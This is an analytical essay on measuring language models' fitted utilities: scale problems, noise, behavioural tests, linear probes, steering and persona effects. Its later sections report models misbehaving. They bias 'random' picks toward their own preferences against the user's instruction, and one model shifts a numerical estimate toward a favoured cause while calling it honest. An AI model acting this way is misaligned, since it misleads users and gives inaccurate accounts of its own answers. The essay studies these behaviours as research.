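The cosine similarity between two models' utilities depends on where each list puts its zero. Suppose one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. The models rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. Adding 10 to every utility raises it to 0.99. If we subtract each list's average from the original utilities, the lists become −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1, and the similarity is −1, as it should be.

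The cosine similarity of centred lists is their Pearson correlation, which doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit. Mazeika and colleagues don't say in their section on convergence whether they centred the utilities. They probably did, since they describe the results as correlations and call similar grids Pearson correlations in their appendix. Their utilities also lie roughly between −3 and 3, as centred values would. If they did centre them, the finding passes the test on an interval scale. Reporting rank correlations as well would make it pass on an ordinal scale too.

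The paper offers a second measure, the standard deviation of each outcome's utility among models with similar scores on a test of general knowledge. This standard deviation fell as models became more capable. Unless researchers have scaled every model's utilities to the same spread, the measure mixes disagreement with differences in unit. After that scaling, it adds little information beyond the correlation, because the average squared difference between two centred lists with a standard deviation of 1 is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation, so one measure must fall when the other rises.

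Noise could produce some of the convergence without any change in values, because random error in either model's measured utilities lowers the correlation between them. Suppose two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9. If refitting each model's utilities from fresh answers gives a correlation of only 0.5 with the first fit, the observed correlation between the models will be about 0.45. If refitting gives 0.95, the observed correlation will be about 0.86. GPT-4o's utilities were very stable when the researchers refitted them at different temperatures, but smaller models answer less consistently. Researchers could correct for this noise by measuring each model's stability.

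Agreement on the broad order of outcomes can also hide disagreement on finer questions, both between models and between one model's answers to differently worded prompts. More capable models may be converging only on broad judgments, such as that an asteroid impact is worse than a government shutdown and that both are worse than receiving a kayak. Correlations within categories would show whether they also agree on the finer questions.

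The method can detect sharp differences in outlook. When Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. This shows that the method doesn't always produce high correlations, though the comparison doesn't correct for noise in weaker models.

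### Comparing values across prompts

One model's utilities can be as hard to compare across prompts as two models' utilities are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a result that makes the difficulty precise. They study a developer who has preferences between whole language models, each of which answers many prompts. If these preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and satisfy the independence axiom, each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the developer prefers the language model with the higher total expected score. Another set of scores r′ represents the same preferences exactly when

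r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The multiplier a is the same for every prompt, but b can differ between prompts. The scores therefore have a shared unit and a separate zero for each prompt. Suppose a dangerous answer to a medical question scores 0 and a correct one 100, while a clumsy reply to a request for a poem scores 0 and a polished one 0.2. Subtracting 500 from both medical scores would put the correct answer below the polished poem without changing the developer's preferences, so it is meaningless to say that the correct answer scores higher than the poem. But under every admissible transformation, the gain from correcting the medical answer is 500 times the gain from polishing the poem.

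The shared unit comes from preferences between language models that do better on one prompt and worse on another. Choices between responses to the same prompt never involve this tradeoff. If a labeller almost always chose a correct medical answer over an incorrect one, and a polished poem over a rough one, a Bradley–Terry fit would give the two improvements about the same size.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers. They then ran 401 comparisons between two language models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of these comparisons, while training on simple choices did so in 83%. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs that the choices leave out.

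They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. That argument fails because the model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in repeated choices and makes no assumption about how the size of improvements varies between pairs.

Researchers who fit a language model's utilities separately in a news article and a school essay are in a weaker position than Whitfill and Slocum's developer. Setting "no change" to zero gives each context a reference point, but each context still has its own unit, because the researchers never ask the model to trade an outcome in one against an outcome in the other. To find a common unit, they would have to ask for such trades. For instance, the model could choose whether to get its preferred outcome in the article and its less preferred one in the essay, or the reverse.

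## Do fitted utilities show that a model values anything?

When researchers say that GPT-4o values lives in Japan above lives in the United States, they could mean three things:

- A utility function summarises the model's answers to forced choices.
- The same utilities predict what the model does in other situations, such as what advice it gives or how well it works.
- Something inside the model plays the part that valuing plays in a person, who acts to bring about what they value.

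Forced choices alone can show only that fitted utilities summarize a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". They offer evidence from open-ended answers and from inside the models.

### Why a summary shows so little

Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list has a utility function, whatever produced the ranking. A balance scale tips towards the heavier of two objects, so weight is a perfect utility function for its "choices". A program that picks whichever of two words comes first in the alphabet also has a utility function. Utilities fitted to enough of its choices would predict the others, but that wouldn't show that the program values the words it picks.

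Language models can follow a rule like this too. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked their method by asking five models to rank a list of entities alphabetically. The models did so almost perfectly, and these rankings did not correlate with their preference rankings. Utilities fitted to the alphabetical answers would be at least as coherent as those fitted to the preferences.

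Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes the orthodox view of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, in which preferences between acts are fundamental and utilities only represent them. Critics object that such representations are so easy to construct that we can't learn from them what is going on in the chooser's mind.

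Choices don't even show which quantities a chooser uses. One chooser might multiply the probability of a prize by its utility and pick the gamble with the larger product. Another might square both numbers before multiplying them. If all the utilities are positive and each gamble has a single prize, the two always pick the same gamble. The same utility function fits both equally well, although only the first chooser calculates expected utility.

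### Free answers and advice

To see whether utilities predict anything beyond forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The share of answers that named the option with the highest utility grew with model size and exceeded 60% for the largest models.

This is far above chance if each question has many possible answers. With ten options, random answers would match 10% of the time. But an open question about which painting to save is still a question about preferences. A model that always named the most famous painting would score well, because it would also pick that painting in pairs. Like the agreement between ratings and choices, the result is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the forced-choice format.

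Slama and colleagues tested behaviour further from the original question. They used five leading models from two companies, which they didn't name, and kept written reasoning to a minimum. The models compared all 2,556 pairs from a list of 72 entities and also ranked 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The resulting rankings correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused to give donation advice more often for entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

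These correlations are impressive, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" may be nearly the same question for a model, since the advice on pairs matched the preferences even more closely than the direct rankings did. The prompt also said the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the model to answer from its own preferences. The refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to refuse more often for some entities than for others.

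The link was much weaker when the models had to do a task well. The researchers gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed a trend in the opposite direction, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, even though its correlation with preference was 0.64.

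The researchers found no significant effect on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, or on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. However, on GAIA they had only 1,325 runs per model for preferred entities and the same number for dispreferred ones. At an accuracy of around 50%, a test of that size would usually miss a difference of less than about four percentage points, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on reading questions.

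Tagliabue and Dung found agreement between models' stated preferences and their behaviour in experiments on AI welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for a model. But the models' answers were inconsistent when the prompts changed, and Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare at all. The agreement doesn't show that satisfying a preference is good for the model.

### Rewarding good work with preferred outcomes

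*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, is the most direct test of whether preferences motivate models. They took the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted held-out choices well, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and offered each one outcomes from its own ranking as rewards.

Each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given religion. For each comparison, the model received two prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third.

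A panel of three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) judged the two pieces of work in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and decided by majority vote. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four kinds of outcome, or 8,400 in total. The panel declared a tie in more than half of them, leaving 3,865 with a winner.

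Work rewarded with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the method could detect a change in quality.

| What differed between the two prompts | Version whose wins are counted | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
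|---|---|---|---|
| Promised outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An exhortation to do excellent work | With the exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer or translator | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The exhortation improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. The preferred outcomes might still have had a small effect, but the top of their confidence interval is only 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the exhortation. Their average effect, if any, was therefore probably less than about 14% as large as the exhortation's.

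Researchers worry about biased rankings. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the experiment, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. The experiment provides no evidence that such rankings affect how well the models write.

### Could the test have missed a real preference?

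One reply is that a model already working at full effort has no room to respond to a reward. Work written under the exhortation had easily beaten work from the ordinary prompt, which shows that the judges could still recognise better work. When Zhou and Ackerman compared work written for preferred outcomes with work from the same ordinary prompt, the work for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time.

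This rules out a ceiling on quality but does not fully rule out a ceiling on effort. The exhortation made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer work. A model might do its best every time and interpret the exhortation as a request for something more elaborate. It could still value some outcomes more than others, just as a conscientious doctor may work equally hard for every patient and still care more about some of them. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own results, training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences on the models' work.

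The rewards may also have been too weak. If so, larger gaps in utility should have produced more wins, but Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend as the gap grew from 0.31 to 4.23. However, these gaps are measured relative to the noise in the model's choices, so a gap of 4 shows that the choice is easy, not that the stakes are high. A model could always prefer saving 60 pandas to saving one and care little about either. It is harder to argue that a model would care little about 1,000 human lives, but even that reward didn't produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

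The researchers still found no effect on the essay task when they turned reasoning on, so a lack of reasoning does not explain the earlier result. They also found no reliable advantage on other kinds of task. On a set of programming problems, for example, the models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

The models may have ignored the reward because they didn't believe in the sponsor. The prompts also told them not to mention the sponsor or the funding in their work. But the prompts with harmful outcomes gave the same kind of instructions, and those outcomes did lower the quality of the work. The researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid helping with them, so the poorer work may be a partial refusal. Utilities may also affect effort only when an outcome is extremely bad. Adding the harmful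 outcomes to the list used for fitting utilities would help distinguish these explanations.

### When preferences affect answers

Other experiments have found that preferences influence what models do, even against the user's wishes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a user described two of the activities and asked the model to pick one at random. If the model followed the instruction, its ratings should not have predicted its picks.

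For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Giving the model a clock for making random choices only reduced the correlation to 0.53, because it often read the time before deciding which activity that time stood for. With a coin to flip, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, but Opus 4.7 did at a lower one. In one example, it picked climbing a mountain over a nightclub, and it used a different rule when the time would have selected the nightclub.

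A model might be trying to help by giving ratings that reflect what it thinks is good for the user. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of the benefit to the user and found that a model's own preference ratings usually explained its picks better than these did. But the two sets of ratings were highly correlated, and the benefit ratings explained the picks better for Claude Opus 4.8 at its second-highest reasoning setting.

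In another experiment, a user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. Money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated about 54 million spots, then kept lowering its assumptions until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, and it repeatedly described its answer as honest.

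This seems to conflict with the writing experiment, since a promised outcome changed the model's answer in the bet. This may be because the model can secure the good cause in the bet by writing a suitable number, but doesn't have that control over the result of a competition. The bet also compares a good cause with a bad one, a much cruder contrast than most in fitted rankings.

Effort sometimes varies with preferences too. Betley and colleagues asked models to send Bitcoin to various recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The correlation between the number of attempts and how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so only Claude's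 result is clear.

Preferences can also predict some parts of behaviour better than others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* predicted last-round outcomes in several games from models' answers to preference questions. In the last round, the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the other player's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

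### Looking for utilities inside the model

Behaviour can't show directly whether a model contains anything like a value. Researchers therefore also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts some property from these numbers. For activations x₁ to xₙ, it predicts a utility of

û = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

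where a program chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit known examples. The weights define a direction among the activations, and an outcome has a higher predicted utility if its activations lie further along that direction.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on model activations to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted without using activations. The researchers take this as evidence that the activations represent utility.

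Critics object that a larger model has more activations, which gives a researcher more directions to choose from. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations for each token, and a layer of the 70B version has 8,192. Either is enough for a probe to fit almost any 500 numbers exactly, including random ones. Testing the probe on new choices helps, but it could still pass by memorising the utility of each outcome if the same outcomes appeared in its training data. A test is more convincing if it uses outcomes that were not used to train the probe.

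Even then, the probe may be detecting what a sentence describes instead of how the model evaluates it. A probe can predict that a model ranks an asteroid impact low just by detecting that the sentence is about a disaster. Larger models may represent all such facts more clearly, and their steadier choices also give the probe a less noisy target. A useful test would be whether utility probes improve more with model size than probes for other properties do. Defenders of the finding reply that we should expect larger models to represent values better, as they do everything else.

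In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) address several of these objections. They fitted utilities to the choices Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between pairs of tasks, then trained probes to predict those utilities from the models' internal activations. On tasks not used in training, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics not used in training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on a separate program that only encodes the content of text did worse.

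They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When Gemma acted as an ordinary assistant, the probe scored harmful responses 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful responses scored 1.15 higher. Scores from the probe on the text encoder didn't reverse, so the words in the conversation alone are unlikely to explain the reversal.

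Finally, they altered the activations directly, a method called *steering*. While Gemma read two tasks, they pushed the activations for one task along the probe's direction and those for the other task the opposite way. Gemma's chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the direction of the push. Pushing along a random direction had no effect.

Steering didn't have a comparable effect on Qwen, even though Qwen's probe made better predictions. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that a direction causes preferences, which is a reason for caution about the earlier probes. Gilg and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that predicted preferences, so the model may not store its utilities in a single place.

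The probes don't solve the problem of scale either. They are trained to predict fitted utilities, so they reproduce whatever spacing was assumed in the fit. A correlation of 0.87 is also far too low to distinguish evenly spaced utilities from stretched ones.

### Four views of what a utility is

Disagreements about these experiments often come from different ideas of what a preference is. The forum post *methodology for inferring propensities of llms* makes this point about research on dangerous tendencies in AI. It also suggests that researchers may avoid questions about a model's psychology for the same reasons that once made behaviourism attractive.

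On the *as-if* view, a utility is only a good summary of choices, for people as well as models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues take a practical approach of this kind in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model how likely various unknown facts are and what it would decide, then calculate which penalties for different mistakes would best account for its decisions. The as-if view requires the choices to satisfy the relevant axioms and the summary to predict new choices of the same kind. On this view, the writing experiment shows a limit on what the summary covers but doesn't make the summary false.

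Others think we are justified in attributing a preference to a model when it explains many kinds of behaviour better than rival explanations, such as following instructions or habits from training. Betley and colleagues reason this way when they infer some of a model's values from how well those values explain its answers, though they don't assume that the model pursues them everywhere. On this view, the biased random picks count in favour of preferences and the writing experiment counts against them. It is reasonable to conclude from both that current models have some preferences that affect their answers, but that a high fitted utility is a poor guide to their effort.

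Choices about a model's own activities may be better evidence for this view than choices about distant lives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that models have strong and stable preferences about how they spend their time. They avoid tedious tasks, and not only because those tasks are long. They also avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and tasks from real estate and retail, which their training doesn't obviously explain.

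Some people hold that valuing requires an *internal cause*, so no pattern of behaviour is enough to show it. They would look for an internal state that represents how good an option is, changes when the model's evaluation changes, and alters the model's choices when researchers manipulate it. A direction in Gemma's activations passes all three tests for choices between tasks, while one in Qwen's has passed only the first two. Even Gemma's direction might represent willingness to do a task rather than how good the task is. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether a promised outcome moves Gemma's activations along the direction while it writes an essay, and whether steering along the direction improves the essay.

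The remaining view is that the preferences belong to a *played character*, the helpful assistant that the developer trained the model to play. On this view, "GPT-4o values lives in Japan" describes the assistant, much as a statement about Hamlet's wishes describes Hamlet and not the actor. Another possible explanation for larger models' more coherent utilities is then that these models play the same character more consistently. The improvement in probes doesn't refute this explanation, since a model that plays a character better may also represent the character's preferences more clearly.

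If the character view is right, preferences should change with the role, so a ranking that persisted through every role would be evidence against it. Gemma's results partly fit this view. Its utilities as the evil character correlated at −0.15 with its utilities as the assistant, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that all the characters shared. Yet a probe trained only on the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, and steering along the probe's direction changed the choices of every character they tested. The characters seem to share some of the machinery for evaluating tasks, even though they prefer different ones. This sharing may not be general, because the researchers found almost none between Qwen's ordinary assistant and a version further trained to be a sadist.
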